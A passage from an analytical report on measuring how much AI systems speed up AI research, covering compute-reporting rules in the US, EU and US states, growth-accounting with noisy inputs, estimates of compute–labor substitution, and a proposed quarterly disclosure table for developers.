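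The cluster reports would have been more useful for attribution, because companies would have had to state how much computing power each cluster had. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, but DatacenterDynamics pointed out that the order didn't specify the number format. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit ones, so the threshold was about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit or 50,000 at 8-bit. A cluster exactly at the threshold could finish a run of 10^26 operations in 29 days at 40% utilization, so a developer could train a reportable model on a cluster below the threshold by running it for longer. Microsoft, as the owner, would probably have reported the clusters that OpenAI rented, so analysts would still have had to work out who used the chips.

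The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent developers a mandatory survey in January 2024. That September, it proposed quarterly reporting in the Federal Register notice *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have had to tell BIS about any qualifying training run or computing cluster, including those planned for the next six months, by the 15th of January, April, July and October. They would then have had 30 days to answer questions from BIS. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop.

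Quarterly reports are frequent enough for an attribution study, but BIS promised to ask only about training activities, control of the model's weights, safety tests and other risks. It could have asked for the FLOP of each run, but the rule didn't require it to. The rule also left unclear whether pretraining and reinforcement learning counted as one training run or two. A developer that used 6 × 10^25 operations on each would have had to report a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations if they counted as one, but nothing if they counted as two.

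BIS had not finalized the rule by November 2024, according to the proposal's entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws (2024). President Trump revoked the underlying order on January 20, 2025, in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). The government presumably still has the answers to the January 2024 survey, but they may not contain much, since BIS thought when it proposed the rule that the 10^26 threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

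According to Defense One (2026), Trump's own order of June 2026 instead encourages developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, and forbids agencies to require licenses or advance approval. An earlier version asked for 90 days, but the administration dropped it after companies complained of overregulation. Officials can use early access to test what a model does, but they can't tell from the tests how much compute went into it.

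### What the EU counts as training compute

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that amount or learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for the compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and the method behind it.

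Under a separate duty, developers of general-purpose models, including smaller ones, must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this documentation includes the training compute, training time and energy used. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. Free, open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

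The guidelines specify which compute counts, which Epoch AI's documentation leaves partly open. Compute for reinforcement learning counts, as does compute for generating private synthetic data. If a model writes 100 examples and the developer trains on only the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Compute for training a teacher model doesn't count, nor does compute for experiments that improve a model "only through lessons learnt by humans".

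The next table applies these rules to an invented developer that trains one model a year for release. Its research compute triples, mainly because it runs more experiments.

| Use of compute | Counted by the EU | Year 1 (10^25 FLOP) | Year 2 (10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Yes | 20 | 20 |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes | 10 | 20 |
| Writing private synthetic data | Yes | 5 | 10 |
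| Training a teacher model | No | 15 | 30 |
| Training reward models, which score answers | No | 2 | 4 |
| Evaluations | No | 4 | 16 |
| Exploratory experiments | No | 44 | 200 |
| All research compute | | 100 | 300 |
| Reported training compute | | 35 | 50 |

The reported figure grows 1.4-fold. A study that used it in place of research compute would underestimate growth by 0.74 on a logarithmic scale. With r = 1 and a = 0.6, the study's residual would be 0.45 too large, which is about half of a typical year's growth in algorithmic efficiency. The figure is much better suited to its purpose of measuring one model's training compute.

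Agents make the exclusion for experiments harder to apply. If an agent runs an experiment, reads the result and rewrites the training code, a human may not have learned anything. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, so a developer could reasonably include the agent's experiment. Reported training compute would then rise as agents took over experiments from people, even if the experiments stayed the same. A researcher comparing reported compute in 2025 and 2027 would need to know how each developer had interpreted the rule.

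### A 30% margin, and estimates made in advance

Developers may use any counting method that they believe is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. If a developer reports 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25. This margin is much narrower than that of Epoch AI's best grade, which allows for an error of up to a factor of three. But errors in two reports can compound, so if a developer reports fivefold growth between two models, the true growth could be anywhere from 2.7-fold to 9.3-fold.

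At either extreme, the study's estimate of growth in algorithmic efficiency would be wrong by 0.62, or about two-thirds of a typical year's growth. But a developer would probably use the same method both times, so much of the error would cancel. The guidelines also ask developers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, so a researcher with access to those records could correct for a change of method.

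Mistakes in method can be much larger than 30%. The guidelines give the formula 6 × parameters × tokens for some dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. A developer that applied it to DeepSeek-V3's total parameters, instead of the active ones, would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is 18 times too high and well above the EU threshold, while V3's correct total is below it. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, written for the Commission, discusses the difficulty of estimating compute for complex designs and calls for standard methods. It also discusses the problem of verifying both declared and undeclared runs. One obvious check is to calculate the total from chip time as well as from parameters and tokens, but the guidelines let developers use either method alone.

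The Commission expects developers to make their first estimate before pretraining starts, when they plan how many chips to use. An advance estimate is less accurate than a record of the finished run, but it is useful for research because it doesn't depend on what the developer later decides to release. If GPT-4.5 had fallen under these rules and OpenAI had then kept it private, the Commission would still have had an estimate of its compute. Developers may not have to notify the Commission of models they never intend to sell, because the Act's definition excludes models used only for research before they reach the market.

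The EU also defines a model more broadly than most databases do. Everything a developer builds on one large pretraining run counts as the same model, so DeepSeek's R1 would be a later stage of V3. The EU figure might therefore cover the original model and several years of updates. It would then be hard to match with the benchmark scores of any one release, unless the developer's records show how much compute the model had used by the release date.

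Because the threshold is fixed, the notifications are also most likely to miss the small, efficient models that best demonstrate algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows 2.5 times a year, as in earlier examples, a capability that takes 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP this year will take 10^25 next year and 4 × 10^24 the year after. The Commission can change the threshold to keep up with technology, but notifications from before and after the change would not be directly comparable.

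### What the Commission has received

These duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand information from developers and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before the duties began, such as xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025.

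GPT-5 came out on August 7, 2025, five days after the duties began. The Commission expected developers with such models ready or in training to notify it within two weeks of August 2. If GPT-5 took more than 10^25 FLOP, as seems likely, and OpenAI followed the guidelines, the Commission has had an official estimate for more than a year. Outsiders still rely on Epoch AI's judgment that GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5.

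As of November 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published any figures from the notifications. The Act requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The list would not include how much compute each model used. Nor would being listed show that a model used at least 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission can add models that used less.

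### State laws use compute to choose companies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has the same 10^26 threshold as Biden's order. The threshold covers the original training run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have the heaviest duties and must publish a safety framework and assess the risks of their models. When a company releases a new model, it must also publish a report on matters such as the model's intended uses, but the law doesn't require the report to state the training compute.

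SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data in its description of training compute, so its count may differ from the EU's. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining, 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic training data. It would report 1.1 × 10^26 to the Commission, but could calculate 9 × 10^25 under SB 53 and conclude that the law didn't apply.

Unlike most of these rules, SB 53 also covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from this use, such as a model escaping control. A company could comply without revealing how many agents it runs or how much work they do.

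New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's original version would have applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models, so each company near that amount would have had to add up its training costs. The final version uses revenue instead, as California's law does. Illinois lawmakers have taken up a frontier AI bill, SB 315. It would help measure AI's contribution to AI progress only if it made companies report how much compute they use, rather than just using compute to decide which companies it covers.

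None of the rules in force requires developers to report their total research compute over a year, their number of researchers, or the compute their agents use. An analyst could add up the EU figures for all the models a company started training in a year, but would have to split the compute for runs that continue into the next year, and the total would still omit most experimental compute.

### Confidentiality and the case for releasing totals

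Regulators have promised to keep secret what they collect. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive", and the Defense Production Act prohibits its publication unless the president decides that keeping it secret would harm national defense. The European Commission says it will protect trade secrets and confidential business information under Article 78 of the AI Act.

A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticizes Article 78 of the EU AI Act for favoring companies. Regulators may disclose information only where it is "strictly necessary", which the Act doesn't define, while a company can often block access just by claiming that the information is confidential. The Act does say that secrecy must not hinder enforcement, but this doesn't help researchers who want to measure AI's contribution to AI progress, because their work isn't enforcement.

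Developers have a commercial reason to keep compute figures secret, since the figures could help their competitors. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's investigation on similar grounds. The argument from competition is much stronger against publishing one company's latest figure than against publishing an old total for the whole industry.

Even unpublished figures have some value for research, because developers that keep records under a common definition can later release comparable figures or show them to an approved researcher. Without a duty to report, a company may not be able to reconstruct in 2030 how much compute it used for a model in 2026. Reporting also seems to take little staff time. BIS estimated that its rule would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year, and that at most 15 companies exceeded its thresholds. If all 15 had to report, each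 would need about two weeks of one employee's time per quarter.

From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly reports that combine and anonymize information about safety incidents. The Commission could do the same with compute by publishing, after a delay, how many models passed 10^25, 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP in each half-year. If only one model were in the top group, rivals might guess who developed it, but they wouldn't learn its exact compute. Researchers would learn whether the largest training runs kept growing fivefold per year after Grok 4, which they can't tell from the public estimates.

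## How errors in the inputs distort the estimate of AI's contribution

Suppose a developer's algorithmic efficiency grows fourfold in a year, while its research compute triples and its research staff grow 1.7-fold. Give compute a weight of 0.6 and staff a weight of 0.4 in the growth-accounting equation, and set r to 1, so that 1% more research effort brings 1% more efficiency. With these invented figures:

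> growth explained by compute and staff = 3^0.6 × 1.7^0.4 = 2.4×
>
> residual = 4 ÷ 2.4 = 1.7×

On a logarithmic scale, the residual is 37% of the year's progress. But an analyst who relied on public sources wouldn't have the right figures. The table sorts the errors in those sources into five types, and its last column shows the residual the analyst would get instead of 1.7×.

| Type of error | Where it occurs | Example | Residual |
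|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Training compute of single models; outside staff counts | Compute growth may be 2.2× to 4×, and staff growth 1.4× to 2.1× | 1.3× to 2.2× |
| Constant bias | OpenAI's power capacity, if it includes cooling every year | Research compute is 30% too low in both years | 1.7×, or 1.8× if the weights change too |
| Drifting bias | Total headcount; Anthropic's compute spending when chip prices change; fixed research shares | The analyst uses total headcount, which grew 2.7× | 1.4× |
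| Missing series | Internal use; research compute at Google DeepMind and Meta; training compute since 2025; national statistics for single companies | The analyst has no compute data and subtracts only staff growth | 3.2× |
| Wrong concept | DeepSeek's reported training cost; training compute as the EU counts it; pay | The analyst uses the final training run, which shrank by half | 4.9× |

In the last row, the residual is larger than all the progress the developer made, because the analyst believes that research compute fell.

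More years of data reduce random noise but not drift. If each year's figure has its own independent error, growth over five years contains only the errors in the first and last figures, so the error per year is about a fifth as large as for growth over one year, but a drift adds a new error every year. For example, if an analyst assumed that research still took 74% of OpenAI's compute in 2025, when Epoch AI puts it at roughly half, they would overstate the growth of research compute by a factor of 1.5 and, in the invented example, get a residual of 1.3×.

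### What else is in the residual

The residual's range of 1.3× to 2.2× corresponds to 19% to 56% of the year's progress. The residual reaches an end of that range only if compute growth and staff growth are both at the top or both at the bottom of their own ranges. If those two ranges are 90% intervals and their errors are independent, the residual's 90% interval is narrower, from 1.4× to 2.0×.

Both ranges assume that efficiency grew fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues collect published estimates of yearly efficiency growth, which vary more than the inputs do. The table uses the same compute and staff growth for each estimate.

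| Estimate of efficiency growth per year | Residual |
|---|---|
| 2.5× (pretraining, at frontier scale) | 1.05× |
| 3× (pretraining) | 1.3× |
| 3.5× (all of model development) | 1.5× |
| 10× (all of model development) | 4.2× |

The last two estimates are of the same thing, but one leaves a modest share of the progress unexplained and the other leaves more than half.

The value of r is also uncertain. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r were 1.2 for compute and staff together, the residual in the example would be 1.4×, and if r were about 1.6, there would be no residual. Ho and Whitfill's article *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) also gives annual growth rates for frontier developers,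 on a logarithmic scale, of 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for efficiency. With a compute weight of two-thirds, these rates imply an r of about 0.96.

The residual includes the effect of every cause the analyst left out, so even a perfectly measured residual would not equal AI's contribution. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most software progress might come from better data, and that a handful of methods that work better at larger scale might account for much of the rest. Suppose that better data raised efficiency 1.3-fold in the invented year and larger training runs raised it another 1.2-fold. That would leave only 1.07× for AI, but an analyst who attributed the whole residual to AI would report 1.7×.

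### How random error shrinks a coefficient

So far this section has taken the weights as given. If a study instead estimates them from data on several developers and years, random error in the data makes compute look less important than it is, which is a worse problem than a wider range.

Suppose that each extra percent of compute growth adds b percent to efficiency growth. The usual way to estimate b is to fit a line by least squares, which amounts to this calculation:

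> estimated b = covariance of measured compute growth and efficiency growth ÷ variance of measured compute growth

Measured compute growth is the true growth (the signal) plus an error. If the error is random, it has nothing to do with efficiency, so it adds nothing to the covariance, which is still b times the variance of the signal. But the error does add to the variance of measured compute growth:

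> estimated b = true b × signal variance ÷ (signal variance + error variance)

Random error in a measured input biases its estimated coefficient toward zero, which statisticians call attenuation. If the error has the same variance as the true input, the estimate is half the true value, so a coefficient of 0.6 comes out as 0.3. Collecting more observations of the same quality doesn't reduce the bias, because both variances stay the same.

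Errors in the inputs distort the estimate more when a study uses growth rates than when it uses levels. Training compute that grows fourfold a year rises about a millionfold over ten years. The best-graded estimates in Epoch AI's database can be off by a factor of up to three, which is so small next to that rise that attenuation lowers the coefficient by less than 3%. Growth rates vary much less. If true yearly growth has a standard deviation of 0.3 on a logarithmic scale, the same errors shrink the coefficient to only 9% of its true value. The drawback of using levels is that compute, staff, revenue and AI use have all risen for years, so it is hard to tell which of them raised efficiency.

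A study looking for AI's contribution would add a measure of AI use to the calculation. Developers with more chips can also run more agents, so AI use tends to rise with compute. If the study measures AI use well and compute badly, AI use becomes the better indicator of how much compute a developer really had, and it picks up the effect that compute lost. When the error in compute varies as much as the signal, and AI use varies as much as true compute, the share of compute's effect that goes to AI is:

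> share credited to AI use = correlation ÷ (2 − correlation²)

The table assumes that AI use has no effect at all and that the study measures it exactly.

| Correlation of AI use with true compute | Share of compute's effect credited to compute | Share credited to AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 26% | 59% |
| 0.9 | 16% | 76% |

With a true compute coefficient of 0.6 and a correlation of 0.8, the study would report an AI coefficient of 0.35 when the true value is zero. The correlation is probably high in practice, because agents run on the same chips as experiments. Errors in the measure of AI use would reduce the false effect, but they would also hide a real one.

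### Errors that move together

Combining two sources helps only if their errors are independent. The average of two independent estimates, each with a typical error of 30%, has a typical error of 21%. If both estimates come from the same press report, the error is still 30%, but their agreement makes the figure look more reliable. You et al. suspect that two matching counts of OpenAI's staff in 2016 share a source.

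Shared errors can also cancel, depending on how the analyst uses the source. Suppose a developer spends $6 billion on research compute and $4 billion on research staff in the second year, prices don't change, and the analyst has correct figures for the first year. If a leaked total is 20% too high and the analyst divides it 60:40, compute and staff growth are both 20% too high, and the residual falls from 1.7× to 1.4×. If the leaked total is right but the analyst divides it into $7 billion for compute and $3 billion for staff, compute growth is too high and staff growth too low, and the residual changes by only 2%. The errors nearly cancel because the weights equal the shares of spending. A wrong total therefore distorts the residual much more than a wrong split of the same size.

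A shared error does the most harm when it appears on both sides of an equation, as when a study derives both efficiency and research compute from training compute. The only published attempt to measure how easily researchers can replace compute at frontier developers has this problem.

### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily research labor can replace compute. If σ is above one, a developer can make up for a shortage of chips with more researchers, or with AI systems that do researchers' work. If it is below one, a shortage of chips eventually limits how much extra researchers can add. The size of that limit depends heavily on the exact value of σ. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a σ of about 0.83 means that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software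 progress only about 30-fold. With compute and labor weighted equally, the same formula gives a limit of about 270-fold at 0.89, and no limit at one or above. Forethought quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of σ.

Whitfill and Wu's 2025 study uses data on DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They took wages from financial statements for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years as a nonprofit. They estimated the remaining wages from job postings, salary websites and news reports, and assumed that salary makes up 40% of total pay. They based the price of compute on cloud rental rates per FLOP and guessed which chips each company was using.

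They assume that each developer chooses the cheapest mix of compute and staff, which leads to this equation:

> ln(research compute ÷ staff) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers. If developers responded by using much more compute per researcher, σ is large. But larger models may require larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, in which the input is the number of experiments a developer can run at close to the size of its largest models. They calculated this by dividing research compute by training compute. Such experiments became more expensive as models grew, even though each FLOP became cheaper.

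| Test | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, so the right-hand column is effectively an estimate of about zero. Whitfill and Wu also simulated random errors in their data, which roughly doubled the standard errors, to 0.66 and 0.42. The 95% intervals for the main estimates are then about 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7. These don't overlap, so the disagreement comes from the choice of what to measure and can't be explained by the random errors they simulated.

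The price of compute matters almost as much. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their tests as qualitatively similar, but their test of the compute price gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 0.89. Taken at face value, a value below one means the two are complements rather than substitutes, though the estimate's interval includes one.

The right-hand column has a deeper problem, because Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute for every company and year, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second equation, once as research compute and once as a control for model size, and it cancels out. This leaves a comparison of headcount with wages and chip prices at a given level of training compute, so the estimate is not based on any information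 about how many experiments anyone ran. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

The estimate that uses raw compute is less sensitive to such errors. If true research compute was always a hundred times the assumed figure, the error changes only the constant, not σ. But if that ratio changed as compute became cheaper, the estimate of σ is wrong. For example, if wages rose tenfold relative to the price of compute while the true ratio of research to training compute tripled, the estimate would be too low by 0.48.

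Whitfill and Wu give an argument for each version. They favor raw compute because its data are better. But they also argue that if raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't have changed the result, as it did completely. The second argument is weak because training compute is a copy of part of what the equation is meant to explain, so adding it can push the estimate toward zero even if raw compute is the right measure.

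In the invented example, the choice between the two versions changes the residual a great deal:

| Assumption | Growth in research effort | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 2.58, raw compute | 2.4× | 1.6× |
| σ = 0, raw compute | 1.7× | 2.4× |
| σ = 0, near-frontier experiments, with training runs also three times as large | None | 4× |

In the last row, the developer can't run any more near-frontier experiments than before, and its new researchers have nothing to test their ideas on. All of the progress ends up in the residual.

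Later work has mostly treated the question as open. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 findings "inconclusive" and say it is unclear whether larger training runs require more experimental compute. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They note that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites the study only to say that compute may be a bottleneck, and does not include that possibility in its own model.

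### Getting better estimates from bad data

An analyst who has two noisy measures of compute with independent errors can correct attenuation by dividing the second measure's covariance with efficiency by its covariance with the first measure. Neither error affects either covariance, so the result is the true coefficient. OpenAI's compute could be a candidate for this method, since its stated power capacity implies 4.5-fold growth in 2025 and its cloud spending implies 3.2-fold growth. But an error that both measures share would remain in the denominator and still shrink the coefficient.

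An instrument, a variable that affects efficiency only through the input in question, works in a similar way. Whitfill and Wu used local wages for skilled workers, which influence what a developer has to pay but shouldn't otherwise affect its research. Their two answers still differed widely, and the instrument was only borderline strong in the version with near-frontier experiments. Late chip deliveries can't serve as an instrument for separating the effects of experiments and agents, because they leave fewer chips for both. This is true even when the cause, such as overheating servers, has nothing to do with how good a developer's ideas are.

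Experiments inside the companies would avoid most of these problems. Ho and Whitfill propose randomizing compute budgets and running tests that isolate the role of data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labor and experimental compute, possibly using AI agents instead of people to save money. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

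The managers' answers could settle whether σ is close to zero, but not whether it is 1 or 2.58. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, doubling compute alone would raise research output 1.5-fold if σ is 1 and 1.6-fold if σ is 2.58, and managers can't estimate their output precisely enough to distinguish the two. If σ is close to zero, doubling either input alone would barely raise output, which managers would probably notice.

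A sensitivity analysis can identify conclusions that don't depend much on the unknown values. METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* estimates that researchers become 2.83 times as productive if AI lets them produce eight times as much code. The estimate hardly changes with σ, which describes how easily coding can replace a researcher's other work, because two effects nearly cancel. If coding can't easily replace other work, researchers spend less time on it, so AI must have sped up each hour of coding by more than eightfold to produce the observed code. But the extra code then contributes less to research. These effects nearly cancel because eight happens to be close to e² (about 7.4), so the result wouldn't carry over to the 45-fold increase in Anthropic's prospectus. It also depends entirely on the eightfold figure measuring useful code.

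Cunningham and colleagues use an upper bound instead. They calculate that AI progress would start to accelerate without growth in other inputs if each extra point on Epoch AI's capability index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They compare this threshold with the fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff, which they consider very likely too high. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, that gain is 9% per point. If even an exaggerated figure is below the threshold, the true one should be too. But the 15% threshold assumes that efficiency triples each year. With the highest estimate in their table, tenfold, the threshold would be about 7%, and 9% would exceed it.

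### How large AI's contribution would have to be

The same kind of bound shows how large AI's contribution would have to be to be detectable in the public data. To conclude that AI contributed, a study has to find more progress than all the other explanations combined could account for, even with the errors least favorable to that conclusion. The table starts from the invented example, in which compute and staff alone raise efficiency 2.4-fold a year, and adds one uncertainty at a time. The last column is the log growth rate with AI divided by the log growth rate without it.

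| Uncertainty added | Efficiency growth AI must add | Speedup of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and staff growth at the top of their ranges | 1.3× | 1.3× |
| Other causes worth up to 1.2× | 1.6× | 1.5× |
| Efficiency growth overstated by a third | 2.1× | 1.8× |
| A compute weight of up to 0.83, the top of the range for Anthropic | 2.4× | 2.0× |

AI would therefore have to double the pace of progress before researchers could be sure of its contribution from a single year's data. If the measurement errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a speedup of about 1.6 times would probably be enough.

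The dispute over σ hardly affects this bound. Even if compute and researchers were perfect substitutes, growth at the top of both ranges would explain a 3.2-fold rise in efficiency instead of 3.1-fold. If σ is lower, compute and staff explain less, which makes AI's contribution easier to detect. The value of r matters more. If r could be as high as 1.2, AI would have to speed up progress 2.3-fold.

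OpenAI researchers' answers about their coding agents implied a speedup of about 1.2, which such a study would miss. If AI caused three-quarters of the acceleration, METR's central estimate for Anthropic implies a speedup of 1.6, which is about the smallest the study could detect if the errors were independent. A speedup that lasted several years would be easier to detect because the random errors per year would shrink, although drifting biases would not.

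## Which disclosures would make attribution possible

Developers could remove most of the errors in the inputs by publishing one table every quarter. The table wouldn't have to describe what any experiment was about.

### A minimum quarterly table

| Item | Unit | Definition that has to stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | H100-equivalent hours, plus FLOP for each run | Includes runs meant for release, even if the company later cancels the release |
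| Experiments | H100-equivalent hours | Includes failed runs and runs that agents start |
| Data generation | H100-equivalent hours | Includes generated text that the developer throws away |
| Internal use | H100-equivalent hours, plus tokens for each model | Covers running the agents, but not the experiments they start |
| Price of compute | Average dollars per H100-equivalent hour | Uses the same price for research as for serving customers |
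| Research staff | Full-time equivalents, by function | Averages over the quarter and lists contractors separately |
| Pay of research staff | Dollars | Spreads the cost of stock over the period in which staff earn it |

Chip time is the main unit because developers can take it from their cluster records, while FLOP also depends on how efficiently each job ran. Developers would need to report both for final runs, since a study uses the FLOP of those runs to calculate algorithmic efficiency. Total FLOP isn't enough to work out a model's size, because it depends on the number of both parameters and training tokens.

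The table should go back to 2023 so that a study can estimate r, the returns to research, from years when AI gave researchers little help. Developers without detailed records for 2023 and 2024 could give yearly estimates.

At least one company already collects data close to what the staff row describes. OpenAI reports that the workweeks its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026. It must have recorded research time by area to calculate this, but it did not publish the number of workweeks.

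### Which items narrow the answer most

In the invented year used earlier, the true residual is 1.7×, but an outsider using typical public sources would estimate it at between 1.3× and 2.2×. If the developer published its exact growth in research compute, the range would narrow to 1.5–1.8×. Publishing its exact staff growth instead would narrow the range only to 1.4–2.0×.

Those ranges apply if the outsider knows how much efficiency grew, which requires knowing the training compute of the models being compared. The next table lists training compute and other items, and each row shows the range for the residual if the outsider lacked only that item.

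| Missing item | What the outsider would know instead | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the models compared | It grew 2.2× to 4× | 1.3× to 2.3× |
| Total research compute | It grew 2.2× to 4× | 1.4× to 2.0× |
| Internal use | Research compute without it grew 2.1× to 3× | 1.7× to 2.1× |
| Prices and pay | Compute's weight is 0.5 to 0.83 | 1.5× to 1.8× |
| Research staff | They grew 1.4× to 2.1× | 1.5× to 1.8× |

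Training compute ranks first because an error in it carries over fully to the efficiency estimate, while an error in research compute is multiplied by its weight of 0.6. The last two rows are nearly equal, so different assumptions could easily reverse their order.

Internal use is only third in this ranking, but it is the one item that could help outsiders estimate AI's contribution directly, with the spending-based method of Cunningham and colleagues. The older estimates behind that method imply that each point on Epoch AI's capability index is worth about as much as 15–30% more inference, on a logarithmic scale. The frontier has gained about 14 points a year, so:

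> yearly growth in research effort from better models = 14 × (0.15 to 0.30) × inference's share of research spending

OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues quote this but had no figure for the share itself. If the share rose from 0.01% to 1%, and compute is 60% of research spending, better models add only 0.01 to 0.03 a year to the growth of research effort. If it rose from 0.3% to 30%, they add 0.4 to 0.8. With r equal to 1, the higher figures would be a large part of a typical year's efficiency growth of 0.92. Outsiders would therefore learn more from the share itself than from the 100-fold increase, although the estimates of inference's value are old and come from different tasks and models.

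### Published proposals

Several groups have proposed similar disclosures. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics of AI research automation and rate how feasible and commercially sensitive each is. Six of the metrics are relevant to attribution.

| Metric | Use in attribution | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute by use | Research compute and internal use | Moderate to high | High |
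| Compute's share of research spending | The weight a | High | Moderate |
| Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Effective labor | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Gains in compute efficiency | Output | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| How researchers spend their time | Which tasks AI has taken over | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys | A direct estimate of AI's help | High | Low |

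The most useful metric is also the most sensitive. The staff survey is the least sensitive, but it is weak evidence. To measure compute by use, Chan and colleagues suggest software that labels each job on a cluster. They warn that a rising compute share could reflect larger training runs rather than automation. This ambiguity matters less when a study uses the share as a weight, but the developer still has to separate internal use from other uses.

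Cunningham and colleagues' wish list is closer to the minimum table. It includes the training compute of models since 2024, staff by seniority and role (researcher or engineer), and spending on experiments and inference over time. They also want each developer to publish its total research spending together with its own price index. The experiments that Ho and Whitfill proposed in 2025 would require more from developers, who would have to reallocate compute as well as report it.

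*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) focuses more on when developers should stop. It points out that existing metrics have no thresholds that would trigger limits, and that no earlier proposal makes further development depend on evidence that the people responsible understand what they are building. Requiring such evidence wouldn't help with attribution, and thresholds could make the data less accurate. Chan and colleagues note that a company might understate its automation if it feared government intervention.

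OpenAI has called for developers to be legally required to report indicators of AI speeding up its own development. In November 2026 it also released one of its internal series, log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token before post-training, so lower scores are better. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model.

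This data on output is valuable, but OpenAI didn't give the inputs needed to explain it. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, a footnote attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mainly to long-term research and compute investment, and only partly to automation. To test that claim, an attribution study would need the training compute behind each score and the growth of research compute and staff.

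Log-perplexity also misses gains a developer makes after pretraining. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A study that relied on this measure would find almost no progress in a period when reasoning models improved greatly. Comparing companies would be even harder, because they divide text into tokens differently and OpenAI tests its models on a private sample of its own code.

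### Objections from the developers

The most serious objection to these disclosures, especially of compute by use, is that they could reveal trade secrets. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the perplexity figures give competitors a clearer picture of the company, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify disclosing them. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that the leading developers probably already understand industry-level technical metrics well, and that companies used to publish much more. In 2020, for example, OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail. This argument is convincing for general scaling results, but less so for one company's current budget.

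A developer could keep the size of its budget secret by publishing only an index, with the first quarter of 2023 set to 100, and each input's share of spending. Growth accounting needs only growth rates and weights, so a study would lose almost nothing. But a rival that learned the true figure for one quarter could calculate all the others. Anthropic's index would be easier to decode than most because its accounts already give total spending on compute.

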